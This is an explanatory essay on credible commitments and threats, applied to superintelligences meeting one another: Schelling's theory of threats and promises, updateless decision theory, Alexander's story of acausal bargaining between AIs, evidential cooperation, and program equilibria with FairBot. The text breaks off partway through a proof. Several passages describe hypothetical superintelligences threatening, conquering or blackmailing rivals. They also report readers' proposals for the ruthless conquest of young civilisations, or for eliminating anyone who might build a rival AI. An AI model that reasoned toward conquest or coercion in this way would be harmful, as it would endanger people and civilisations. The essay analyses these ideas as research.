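# Commitments and threats between superintelligences: can a promise to cooperate with every agent be credible?

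## What makes a commitment, a promise or a threat credible?

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In game theory, a commitment is a restriction an agent places on its own later choices, so that it will act in a set way even when another action would then serve it better. Commitments matter because they change what other agents expect, and therefore what those agents do. A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to expect the agent to act on it.

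Economists and nuclear strategists worked out much of the theory of credible commitment in the middle of the twentieth century, with states, firms and criminals in mind. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have asked the same questions about superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human. A superintelligence that expects to meet others, some of them stronger than itself, might commit in advance to cooperate with all of them, or to cooperate with those that have made the same commitment and punish the rest. Its commitment can influence the others only if they believe it.

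### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners who can each stay silent or inform on the other. Two agents, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
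| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers reflect everything each agent cares about, including the other's welfare if the agent is kind. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A in both cases, so game theorists say it dominates cooperating. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

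Talking beforehand does not help on its own. Each agent can announce that it will cooperate, and each still does better by defecting afterwards.

### Promises and threats

Schelling (1980), an economist who wrote on bargaining and nuclear deterrence, set out the standard account in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A plain commitment fixes what one will do. For example, if a house buyer can bind himself to a final offer of $16,000, the seller must accept it or lose the sale.

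A threat fixes how an agent will react to what another agent does. The first agent declares that it will harm the other unless the other meets its demand, even though carrying out the threat would leave itself worse off. That last condition is part of the definition. If a householder tells a trespasser that she will call the police, and she would want to call them anyway, she is only informing him of her incentives. Schelling prefers to call that a warning.

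A promise is a commitment to another party, who can hold the promiser to it or release them from it. An agreement needs promises whenever it leaves someone an incentive to cheat, but promises can be surprisingly hard to make. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to identify him. Both want the oath to be binding, but they can find no way to make it so unless the prisoner does something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked.

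An agent has to give something up when its promise works, because the other side has complied and now expects its reward, but it loses something on a threat only when the threat fails. So an agent that promises more than it needed to wastes the difference, whereas one that makes an oversized threat loses nothing extra as long as the threat succeeds.

Threats do fail, though, through misjudgement or a lost message, and Schelling worked out how this limits their size. Suppose the target gets 0 by complying, 1 by refusing and escaping punishment, and −X by refusing and suffering it. The threatener gets 1 if the target complies, 0 if the target refuses and nothing happens, and −Y if he carries out the threat. Let him threaten punishment only with probability π. The target prefers to comply when

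0 > (1 − π) − πX, that is, when π > 1/(1 + X).

If the threat has a chance P of failing whatever its size, the threatener expects (1 − P) − PπY, so he should pick the smallest chance of punishment, π, that still deters. If X = 4, Y = 10 and P = 0.1, threatening certain punishment is worth 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, which is worse than making no threat. Threatening a chance of punishment just above one in five is worth about 0.7.

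A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener at least as much as the target, as long as the target expects it to be carried out. Schelling's example is a driver who threatens to crash a new car into someone else's old one. In lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) also rejects the common belief that a threat must hurt its target more.

### Why a forward-looking opponent disbelieves both

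Now suppose A moves first and B replies after seeing A's move. If A defects, B can cooperate, defect or punish. Punishment leaves A 3 worse off, and B 1 worse off, than mutual defection would. Before A moves, B promises to cooperate if A cooperates and threatens to punish if A defects.

```
A cooperates
   ├── B cooperates (keeps the promise)        A  3, B 3
   └── B defects                               A  0, B 5
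A defects
   ├── B cooperates                            A  5, B 0
   ├── B defects                               A  1, B 1
   └── B punishes (carries out the threat)     A −2, B 0
```

A reasons backwards from the ends of the game tree. If A cooperates, B gets 3 by keeping its word and 5 by breaking it. If A defects, B gets 1 by defecting in return and 0 by punishing. B's best reply is to defect in both cases, so A expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it defects. This leaves B worse off too, because it gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had with a binding promise.

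This test is called subgame perfection. A set of plans passes if each agent's plan is a best reply to the others' from every point in the tree onwards, including points that play never reaches. The older test, Nash equilibrium, requires only that no agent could gain by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs, so it does not rule out empty threats. Suppose B plans to exploit cooperation and punish defection. Given that plan, A cooperates and gets 0 instead of −2, while B gets 5. Neither gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on a punishment that B would not want to carry out if A defected.

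The same pair of plans shows why a threat meant to produce mutual cooperation must come with a promise. If B could bind itself only to the punishment, A would cooperate and B would take everything. Schelling gives the example of a government that wants spies to come forward, which has to promise them immunity as well as threaten relentless pursuit.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, shows that a second meeting does not necessarily solve the problem. In his example, two players play a Prisoner's Dilemma exactly twice, and one promises to cooperate in round two if the other cooperates in round one. With the payoffs used here, the promise, if believed, would be worth at least 3 to the other player, who could gain at most 2 by defecting in round one. But the other player knows that the promiser would defect in round two, because no round follows it.

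### Where credibility comes from

Reputation can make a commitment credible when the players have something to lose later. Myerson replaces the second round with a game that has two stable outcomes, one good for both players and one bad for both. The players can then reward cooperation with the good outcome and punish defection with the bad one, and neither response requires a player to act against its interest at the time. Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma endlessly has a similar effect. If one player responds to a single defection by defecting forever, the original defector gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the next round counts at least half as much as the present one.

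Reputation can make a commitment credible only if others can recognise the agent next time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that people can create and destroy software agents easily, and suggest unique agent identifiers as a basis for reputation systems. Without them, an agent with a bad record can come back under a new name. Copying may also help, because if a thousand instances run the same program, a betrayal by one is evidence about all of them. I guess that neither effect matters much in a single encounter with enormous stakes, where an agent would gain more from betrayal now than from any later dealings.

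In such an encounter, reputation offers little protection, and contracts may offer no more. A contract relies on a third party that can detect and punish a breach, and two superintelligences with no stronger power above them would have no such party. Even where one exists, Myerson notes, something must also commit the judges and officials to their duties. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) adds that even human contracts leave out contingencies and are expensive to enforce.

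An agent can also make a commitment credible by removing its own options. The textbook case is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one visibly throws away the steering wheel. Collins writes in *Strategic moves and commitment* that the other side must be able to observe the move and the agent must be unable to reverse it. Hammond and colleagues describe another example, the Soviet Perimeter system, which was built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated the leadership.

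Software that can rewrite itself has trouble making a commitment irreversible, because it may be able to restore an option it deleted. Schlegel and Sun point out that an agent can also change its code after an inspection or keep a hidden copy. Specialised hardware can provide cryptographic evidence of which code it is running, though researchers have demonstrated attacks on such hardware.

The remaining source of credibility is a fixed disposition. Threats from a truly vengeful person and promises from a truly honest one are believable without any other device, but humans find such traits hard to prove. Software may do better, since other agents could read its code or run it on test cases. Programs might even make their promises depend on each other's code. Hammond and colleagues say that this kind of transparency has yet to find practical applications. It also doesn't solve the problem that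 an honest program stays honest only until it has both the means and a reason to rewrite itself.

### Parfit's hitchhiker and updateless choice

Whether an agent would ever have such a reason depends on how it makes decisions. Yudkowsky's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes a test case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A selfish traveller is dying of thirst in the desert. An equally selfish driver, who is extremely good at reading faces, will take her to town if she can honestly say that she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, she will no longer need the driver, so she will have no selfish reason to pay. If she knows that she will reason this way, she cannot honestly say yes, and if she says it anyway, the driver will see that she is lying and leave her to die.

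Both standard theories of rational choice lead to this result. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and paying in town cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome, and paying gives the traveller no new evidence of her rescue when she can already see that she is in town. An agent following either theory, in these forms, makes each decision using what it knows at the time. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the general weakness that such an agent can fail to commit to a choice that is bad when the time comes but is part of the best overall policy.

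An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its own situation, even when doing so now leaves it worse off. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) defines a policy as a complete map from observations to actions. The traveller therefore compares "pay if I reach town" with "refuse if I reach town". Suppose death counts as a loss of $1,000,000. If the driver reads faces perfectly, the traveller loses $1,000 under the first policy and $1,000,000 under the second. Paying is still the better policy if the driver judges correctly only 51 per cent of the time, since the expected loss is $490,510 for paying and $510,000 for refusing.

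Critics object that cases like this reward irrational agents. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) answer this objection for Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. They argue that the predictor responds to what the agent will do, whatever its reasoning, so any agent can collect the money by predictably leaving the second box. They add that even a causal decision theorist would eagerly bind itself to do so before the prediction. Both sides therefore see the value of binding oneself in advance, and they disagree mainly about whether it is rational for an agent that has not done so to act as if it had.

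An updateless agent never later wants to escape its commitment, so its ability to rewrite itself undermines its credibility much less. But the driver has to be able to see that the agent is updateless, because any agent can claim to be, and the claim alone is no more credible than the traveller's word. An updateless agent would also carry out a failed threat if making and honouring it had looked like the best policy in advance.

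Updateless choice does not produce cooperation everywhere either. If a stranger's move does not depend on an agent's policy, the agent still scores higher by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the stranger cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the stranger defects. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for cooperating with an exact psychological twin because the same reasoning determines both moves, so the two either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each. Their argument depends on that link between the two decisions. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), updatelessness makes no difference to an agent's choice in twin games like this.

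### Four policies for dealing with everyone

An agent can decide case by case, or it can adopt a universal policy, one rule for how to treat every agent it meets. Four candidates are:

- cooperate with all;
- cooperate with those who cooperate, and defect on the rest (the conditional cooperator);
- cooperate with those who cooperate, and punish those who do not;
- defect on all.

The next table gives the payoff to the agent on the left when it meets each kind of agent. These payoffs hold if agents can tell in advance what the other will do, and if two conditional cooperators can recognise each other, which is harder than it sounds. Punishment reduces payoffs by the same amounts as in the tree above.

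| | Cooperates with all | Conditional cooperator | Punisher | Defects on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates with all** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Punisher** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defects on all** | 5 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

An agent that cooperates with everyone does well until it meets a defector, when it gets 0 and the defector gets 5. Making its promise more credible makes this worse, because an agent that is certain of the other's cooperation can defect without risk. Schelling made the same point about a game with the same structure, in which an unconditional promise from one side achieves nothing and each side's promise has to depend on the other's performance. Hammond and colleagues likewise warn against AI agents committing to inflexible cooperation. They draw a humorous parallel with the restaurant chain Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" deal,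 which some have blamed for the chain's bankruptcy.

Unconditional cooperators also make things harder for everyone else, because they reward defection. In a population where a share q cooperates with everyone and the rest cooperate conditionally, a newcomer who cooperates gets 3 from everyone. One who defects gets an average of 5q + (1 − q), which is more than 3 when q exceeds one half. If punishers replace the conditional cooperators, the defector's average falls to 5q − 2(1 − q), and defecting is better than cooperating only when q exceeds five sevenths, or about 71 per cent.

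When this extra deterrence fails, the punisher gets 0 from a determined defector, whereas a conditional cooperator would get 1. An agent that can give up 1 to make another lose 3 could also use that power equally well to enforce cooperation or to demand a concession that the other side does not owe anyone, and writers on the subject disagree about where deterrence ends and blackmail begins.

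## Why might a superintelligence promise to cooperate with every other?

The payoffs in that table are for agents of equal strength. Superintelligences that met in space probably would not be equally strong, because one might have had millions of years longer to grow. If the stronger one could take what the weaker one had, it is not obvious why it would promise to share.

One possible reason comes from Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017). An alien society switches on a superintelligence whose goal is to maximise a variable called A. Within milliseconds, it reasons that older superintelligences almost certainly exist, because the universe is 12.8 billion years old, and that one only a few days older would have an unbeatable lead. It concludes that its best hope is to build weapons so destructive that a conqueror would grant it concessions to avoid them. To settle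 the terms early, it simulates the rival it fears most, the oldest superintelligence.

The simulated elder is scared too. It is the oldest, but it couldn't know that when it woke up, so it spent its first milliseconds planning a surrender. It proposes that whichever of them is stronger should protect the other's values, as long as this is not too inconvenient. The younger machine extends the proposal into a universal policy of compromising with every superintelligence that has made the same commitment, a condition that looks circular. After the elder makes a threat on behalf of minds that may never exist, the younger machine also promises to spare any biological civilisation that might one day build a superintelligence. Alexander uses this last promise to explain why humans see no sign of aliens.

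### What the argument assumes

Stripped of the story, the argument needs five premises:

1. A new superintelligence does not know whether it is the strongest, and neither did any of the others when they were new.
2. Without an agreement, the stronger of two superintelligences takes everything.
3. Each of them prefers a guaranteed share to a gamble on being the stronger.
4. Each can tell whether the other has made the same commitment, by modelling it from afar or by examining it when they meet.
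5. Each can bind itself before it learns its rank, and will keep the commitment afterwards.

Alexander supports the claim about ignorance with a model of two stars a thousand light years apart, each with a civilisation at about the same stage. When one civilisation produces a superintelligence, the other may have produced its own at any time in the last thousand years, and the light would not have arrived yet. The new superintelligence therefore cannot tell by looking whether it is first or doomed.

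The younger machine concludes that all reasonable superintelligences will make the commitment, and that it will therefore have complete equality with its elders. Equality doesn't follow even within the story, because the elder offered help only where helping was not too inconvenient. A strong agent could honour that offer by leaving the weaker one a single star system.

### Merging values or dividing territory

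Alexander describes two ways superintelligences can compromise. They can divide territory, leaving the weaker one free to do as it likes around its own star, or they can perform a "values handshake", in which both adopt an average of their two sets of values.

*The Hour I First Believed* (Alexander, 2018), a half-serious essay for April Fools' Day, explains the handshake at more length. Suppose humans build an AI to make paperclips, and aliens build one to make thumbtacks. Both AIs can predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They might then replace themselves with a single successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Neither would have to arm for war, or risk winning one but emerging so weak that a third party could finish it off. Merging also removes the risk that the loser would destroy everything out of desperation.

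A merger can beat a division of territory when some resources suit one goal better than the other. Suppose there are ten iron-rich star systems, each good for 2 units of paperclips or 1 of thumbtacks, and ten copper-rich systems with the numbers reversed. If each AI gets five of each kind and works alone, it makes 15 units of its preferred product. A merged AI can make 20 units of each product. The two AIs could reach the same result by trading systems, but a merged AI doesn't need to bargain, and it deals with third parties as a single agent.

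Averaging can leave one party with nothing, though. Suppose the successor values each paperclip at 0.6 and each thumbtack at 0.4, and every star system is equally good for making either. Then every system is worth more as paperclips, so the successor never makes a thumbtack. With the iron and copper systems it would make both, because a copper system is worth 0.6 as paperclips and 0.8 as thumbtacks. The parties therefore have to agree on shares of the output, or on weights that reflect the available resources as well as the odds of victory.

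Some values can't be merged. If one AI wants as much of something as possible and the other wants as little as possible, a merged AI that weighted both equally would be indifferent to it. Alexander assumes that such opposites are rare, but one of his readers thought they might be fairly common, because biological species often compete for the same things. Another reader worried that after millions of handshakes, an AI's original values would count for almost nothing. Each handshake does reduce their weight, but it also adds the other party's resources. Among n equal parties, each set of values gets a weight of 1/n in a pool n times as large. An AI loses only if the newcomers' share of the weight is larger than their share of the resources, which could happen often to an old AI that keeps merging with young ones.

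### Hofstadter and Drescher

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the name superrationality to the idea that agents might cooperate because they reason alike. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) explains it with a version of Hofstadter's game. Twenty people who cannot communicate each receive the same letter, asking them to cooperate or defect. Cooperating earns every other player $2, and defecting earns the defector $5. If everyone defects, each gets $5, and if everyone cooperates, each gets $38. A lone defector does best, with $43. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting, so defecting dominates, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

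According to the letter, all the players are also highly rational. Hofstadter argued that they should therefore all reach the same answer, as they would in long division. The only possible results are then $38 each if everyone cooperates and $5 each if everyone defects, so he concluded that a rational player cooperates.

Players don't have to be identical for this to work. Suppose one player's cooperation is evidence that raises the probability of each of the other nineteen cooperating by p. Cooperating then brings that player an expected gain of 19 × $2 × p and costs $5, so the gain exceeds the cost when p is above 5/38, or about 13 per cent.

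Players can lose this reason to cooperate if they learn what the others will do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has almost always predicted correctly and who tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice is now almost no evidence about what the others will choose, so defecting is worth $5 more. Every player hears something similar, and nearly all of them defect. Two superintelligences that had studied each other closely would have the same problem unless they had bound themselves to cooperate beforehand.

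Gary Drescher developed superrationality into an account of ethics in his book *Good and Real* (2006). According to the online reference entry *Acausal Trade*, he calls it "acausal subjunctive morality". Here, an agent reasons acausally when it bases its choice on what agents it cannot contact would predict, or would choose by similar reasoning. Drescher's agents are alike enough that each can guess from facts about itself what the other will do. A strong agent might hope to exempt itself by adopting the rule "everyone cooperates except me". Oesterheld, citing Drescher, replies that such reasoning is evidence only that other agents will exempt themselves too.

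The link to superintelligence came up on the forum LessWrong, in comments on Wei Dai's outline of ways human values might survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. One entry in the outline read only "acausal game theory", and a reader guessed that it referred to Alexander's story. Someone replied, crediting earlier comments by Carl Shulman and Vladimir Nesov and citing page 287 of Drescher's book for a different way acausal considerations might lead such an AI to treat humans ethically.

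### A gamble on being the stronger

Whether the deal is attractive depends on how much an agent values additional resources. Suppose two agents are equally likely to be the stronger, and the winner of a fight takes everything. Call the total 1. An agent with linear utility values twice the resources twice as much. An agent whose utility is the square root of its resources gains less from each additional unit, so half of everything is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, to it.

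| | Fight, nothing destroyed | Fight that destroys a fifth | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear utility** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Square-root utility** | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

If utility is linear and fighting destroys nothing, agents gain nothing by splitting resources instead of fighting over them. As one of Alexander's readers observed, an AI that values paperclips linearly would turn down half the universe for a 50.001 per cent chance of all of it. The argument therefore requires diminishing returns, a fight that destroys something, or goals that suit different resources, as in the iron and copper example. Destruction seems the safest of these to assume, because it gives agents a reason to avoid fighting whatever their goals are, unless they want destruction itself.

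If cooperation offers any of these gains, an agent can have a reason to commit even if it rejects superrationality. Suppose it has square-root utility, a fight would destroy nothing, and it commits to splitting equally with anyone who has made the same commitment and fighting everyone else. Its expected utility is 0.71 against a rival that has committed and 0.5 against one that has not. If it doesn't commit, its expected utility is 0.5 in both cases. Committing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, as long as the agents can recognise each other's commitments when they meet and neither knows its rank beforehand. Superrationality is needed in the harder case where the agents never meet or have nothing reliable to inspect.

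### When the stronger agent finds out

Suppose the two agents meet, and one learns that it is stronger. With square-root utility and a fight that destroys nothing, it gets a utility of 1 by fighting or 0.71 by keeping its promise. With linear utility and a fight that destroys a fifth of the total, it gets 0.8 or 0.5. In the second case, self-interest is still a reason to leave the weaker agent up to a fifth of the total, because fighting would destroy that much anyway. Only the commitment gives it a reason to leave the other three tenths it promised.

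The weaker agent has nothing more to offer by then. *Acausal Trade* states a general limit that the weaker side must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger. In Alexander's argument, the stronger agent has already benefited from insurance against being the weaker one.

Decision theorists study the same temptation in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor flips a coin. On tails it asks for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid on tails. Before the flip, someone who would pay expects to gain $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, and by the same reasoning it would share with a weaker rival. In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander applies this to a poor man who asks a rich one for money, on the grounds that each would have agreed to share before knowing who would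 be rich. He admits that the analogy does not address whether the poor man can predict the rich man's thoughts, or whether the poor man decided before he knew he was poor.

Oesterheld shows how learning one's position can also undo a compromise between equals. In the example, two agents will each control a distant machine that makes cake. Both machines will make the same flavour, with strawberry and vanilla equally likely, but the agents don't yet know which. One agent prefers strawberry and the other vanilla, and a portion is worth 2 to the agent that prefers its flavour and 1 to the other. Each can send one portion to itself or 1.2 portions to the other. If each keeps its own portion, it expects a value of 1.5. If they agree to send all the cake to whoever prefers the flavour, that agent gets 2.2 portions worth 4.4, so each expects 2.2. But if the machines turn out to make vanilla, the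 agent that prefers strawberry gets nothing by keeping the agreement and 1 by breaking it. Oesterheld's answer is to fix the terms from the agents' point of view before they learn the flavour, and to ignore later news about who gained.

### Objections from readers

Some superintelligences might never accept the reasoning for cooperating. A LessWrong reader argued that if a rival that rejects it already exists, a new superintelligence has no defence against that rival, and if none exists yet, the safest course is to eliminate everyone who might build one. Another reader agreed that every civilisation was very unlikely to build its AI well enough for it to understand acausal considerations.

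The objection doesn't defeat the promise to compromise. If only a tenth of rivals have committed, the expected utility of the agent with square-root utility is about 0.52 instead of 0.5, and it fights the rest as it would have anyway. The objection is much stronger against the promise to spare young civilisations, because they haven't committed to anything and might produce a rival that never will. One of Alexander's readers recommended peace with existing superintelligences and ruthless conquest of everyone who hadn't yet built one, and called this the "market collusion" theory of AI.

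Other readers asked how much harm the weaker side could do. One wrote that the two sides might agree on an even split if the weaker could wreck 99 per cent of the stronger's star systems. If it could destroy only its own systems, its position would be much worse, and if it could not destroy anything quickly, it might as well enjoy its resources until the stronger side arrived to take them. Readers disagreed about which case was realistic. One proposed a constant rain of tiny projectiles near the speed of light, which would use up the defender's energy even if none got through. Another replied that powerful lasers could stop conventional rockets far from their targets, and that even very fast projectiles might fail against a large enough defence. Nobody can settle this without knowing the technology, but the answer mainly affects how much a strong agent would concede out of self-interest.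 A commitment that agents made without knowing their relative strength could still support giving the weaker side a larger share.

A more damaging objection is that a superintelligence may have a good idea of its rank from the start. One reader pointed out that a superintelligence born early in the universe's history is more likely to be the oldest, so it has less reason to insure itself. He expected any general bargain to give older superintelligences a larger share, and to give them all of the gains if they could estimate their rank precisely and didn't mind risk.

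The worked example supports his claim. Suppose one agent has a 90 per cent chance of being the stronger, and a fight would be costless. If both have linear utility, the first agent will not accept less than 90 per cent of the resources and the second will not accept less than 10 per cent, so neither can gain from a deal. If both have square-root utility, the first accepts anything above 81 per cent (0.9²) and the second anything above 1 per cent (0.1²). A deal is then possible, but it would be far from equal.

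One reply is that age may be a poor guide to strength. After an early burst of self-improvement, a superintelligence might grow only as fast as it can reach new stars, so a lucky location could matter more than an early start. There might also be an even older rival whose light has not arrived. The other reply is that a superintelligence could decide as if it did not know its date of birth either. Alexander's 2018 essay suggests something like this: strong superintelligences might give weaker ones extra weight so that they do better if they turn out to be the weak ones. This works for an agent that is updateless about when and where it was born. An agent that becomes updateless only after checking the date has no reason to be so generous.

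The duty to spare future minds is also hard to make precise. On LessWrong, one reader objected that almost any action lowers the chance that some possible mind will exist, so a promise to protect them all seems to forbid almost everything. The reply was that a superintelligence would weigh possible minds by how likely they are to exist and how easy their goals are to satisfy, and would favour the more useful trading partners. This makes the policy workable, but the promise no longer covers everyone. A reader of the 2017 repost also argued that if an older superintelligence interferes with a civilisation and so changes which AI it builds, that AI owes its existence to the interference. A duty to every possible AI would then require the older one both to interfere and to stay away.

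### Later versions of the idea

Alexander's 2018 essay extends the handshake to a pact among all superintelligences in all universes, each of which would adopt the average of everyone's values. He argues that joining would always be better than staying out, even for a purely selfish agent, and that the result would be a single entity that follows the moral law as utilitarians understand it. The claim that joining is always better is too strong, because a superintelligence with linear utility, good odds of winning a fight and little to fear from one would do better outside the pact.

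Oesterheld's argument applies superrationality to agents who will never meet, and does not rely on the fear of conquest. The universe, or a multiverse, probably contains an enormous number of agents, some of whom reason alike. When one of these similar agents promotes the others' values while giving up little of its own, its choice is evidence that the others are doing the same elsewhere. This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

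In Oesterheld's simplest model, n agents make perfectly correlated choices. Each can produce an amount b for its own values, or an amount c for each of k agents picked at random from the n. If all agents help, each can expect help from n × k/n = k others, so helping is better whenever kc is greater than b. His example is an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can produce 1 for its own values or 100 for the values of distant agents, and should choose the 100.

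Agents that refuse to cooperate make no difference to this calculation. Even if 99.99 per cent of agents have choices unrelated to one's own, a billion might remain, and if cooperating makes each of those one percentage point more likely to cooperate, one can expect 10 million more cooperators. The agents that benefit don't need to be able to reciprocate. A policy of cooperating with everyone requires no inspection or punishment, but it therefore offers little protection in an actual encounter. Oesterheld thinks that the conditions for superrationality are usually absent on Earth, where people have better evidence about each other than their own choices.

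An agent must also accept that its choice can matter as evidence even where it has no effect. An agent that follows causal decision theory rejects this and would bind itself only where the commitment could influence something in the future, which excludes most distant agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk states in its *Overview* of evidential cooperation that the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

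In 2023 Andrew Critch proposed a version he called acausal normalcy. He thinks simulating another civilisation, as Alexander's machine does, is an inefficient way to reach an agreement, because each side can instead write out an argument or a proof about the other. He also thinks bargains with particular partners matter less than norms that almost any reflective civilisation would endorse. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, under which aliens should, for example, get consent before visiting Earth. Respecting boundaries is closer to dividing territory than to merging values, and a strong agent would give up much less this way than by accepting an equal share. Critch doubts that the norms are compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

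In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" for whatever entities' preferences dominate at the largest scale, such as ancient superintelligences, the operators of a simulation that humans live in, or gods. He argues that such a host probably exists and may have settled on norms, though he allows that its members might be in conflict. A new superintelligence would have prudential and moral reasons to respect any such norms and to approach the host with humility. It would not get to decide for itself how much weight it deserves. Bostrom lists "one civilization one vote" as one conceivable rule, along with rules that give more votes to older or more powerful civilizations.

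Bostrom notices that some prudential reasons for following cosmic norms depend on uncertainty about one's own position, so a better-informed civilisation might no longer have them. The stronger agent exposes the same weakness in Alexander's bargain. Bostrom suggests that the host may therefore care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what it wants. He thinks an AI's cooperativeness depends partly on its decision theory and partly on how easily resources satisfy its goals. He observes that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. With square-root utility, the certain galaxy is worth 1 and the gamble 0.1, whereas an AI with linear utility would be indifferent between them.

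## Can each side promise to cooperate only if the other has promised the same?

The younger machine in Alexander's story promises to compromise with every superintelligence that has made the same commitment. This promise never seems to end when written out in full. A will cooperate with B if B has promised to cooperate with agents that have promised to cooperate with agents that have promised, and so on. In practice, A also has to know what B will do before it can act, but B is waiting to find out what A will do.

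Computer scientists and economists have found several solutions using a model called a program game, in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs a move. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one.

The examples below use the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a program game, a player who switches to a treacherous program can lose the other's cooperation because the other's program reads the new one, whereas in the ordinary game switching to defection doesn't affect the other's move.

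### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest solution is a program that cooperates if the text of the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They credit the idea to R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard, who published it in the 1980s, and to Moshe Tennenholtz, who reproduced it in 2004 when he introduced program equilibrium.

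If both players submit CliqueBot, each program finds a match and both players get 3. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so this is a program equilibrium.

There is no regress because "the same promise" just means the same string of characters, so neither program has to predict anything. But this makes CliqueBot extremely fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs will defect on each other if one contains an extra comment, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of these programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A designer could add a list of acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which programs to include. Superintelligences built around different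 stars would have almost no chance of writing identical code.

### The program folk theorem

Copy-matching can enforce many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result that describes every outcome an equilibrium can produce. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it in terms of each player's minimax payoff, the most the player can get when the others try to keep its payoff as low as possible. A set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce it by choosing their moves independently, with or without randomising, and each player gets at least its minimax payoff.

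In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, because a player can guarantee at least that much by defecting. Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, but so can very unequal outcomes. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate 40 per cent of the time when playing as A, and always cooperate when playing as B. Otherwise, defect." A then gets an average of 4.2 and B gets 1.2. B would much prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, but if B submits any other program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to switch.

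B could have started with the same demand in its own favour. If each player submits the version that favours itself, the texts don't match and both get 1. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Punishment would make even worse outcomes possible. If a program can hold its opponent to −2, as in the earlier example, the opponent can get less than it would from mutual defection and still have no reason to switch, because no other reply would get it more.

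### Cooperating on proof

A less fragile program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. The obvious way to find out what the opponent does is to run its program, but if both programs do this, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, and neither ever reaches a decision.

FairBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues describe, instead looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it then cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate with it.

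Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but this is much harder to see, because a proof that A cooperates seems to need a proof that B cooperates, which needs a proof that A cooperates, and so on without end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

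The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove the statement "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove statements of this form only when it can already prove P, which is surprising because one would expect it to be able to prove them for every P.

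Call the two FairBots A and B. The proof that they cooperate goes like this:

1. A cooperates if it can prove that B cooperates. So if "B cooperates" is provable, A cooperates.
2. In the same way, if "A cooperates" is provable, B cooperates.
3. Suppose that "A and B both cooperate" is provable. Then each half of the statement is provable separately.
4. By steps 1 and 2, both programs then cooperate.
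5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if "A and B both cooperate" is provable, it is true. They use only the programs' code and basic facts about proofs, so the formal system can go through them too.
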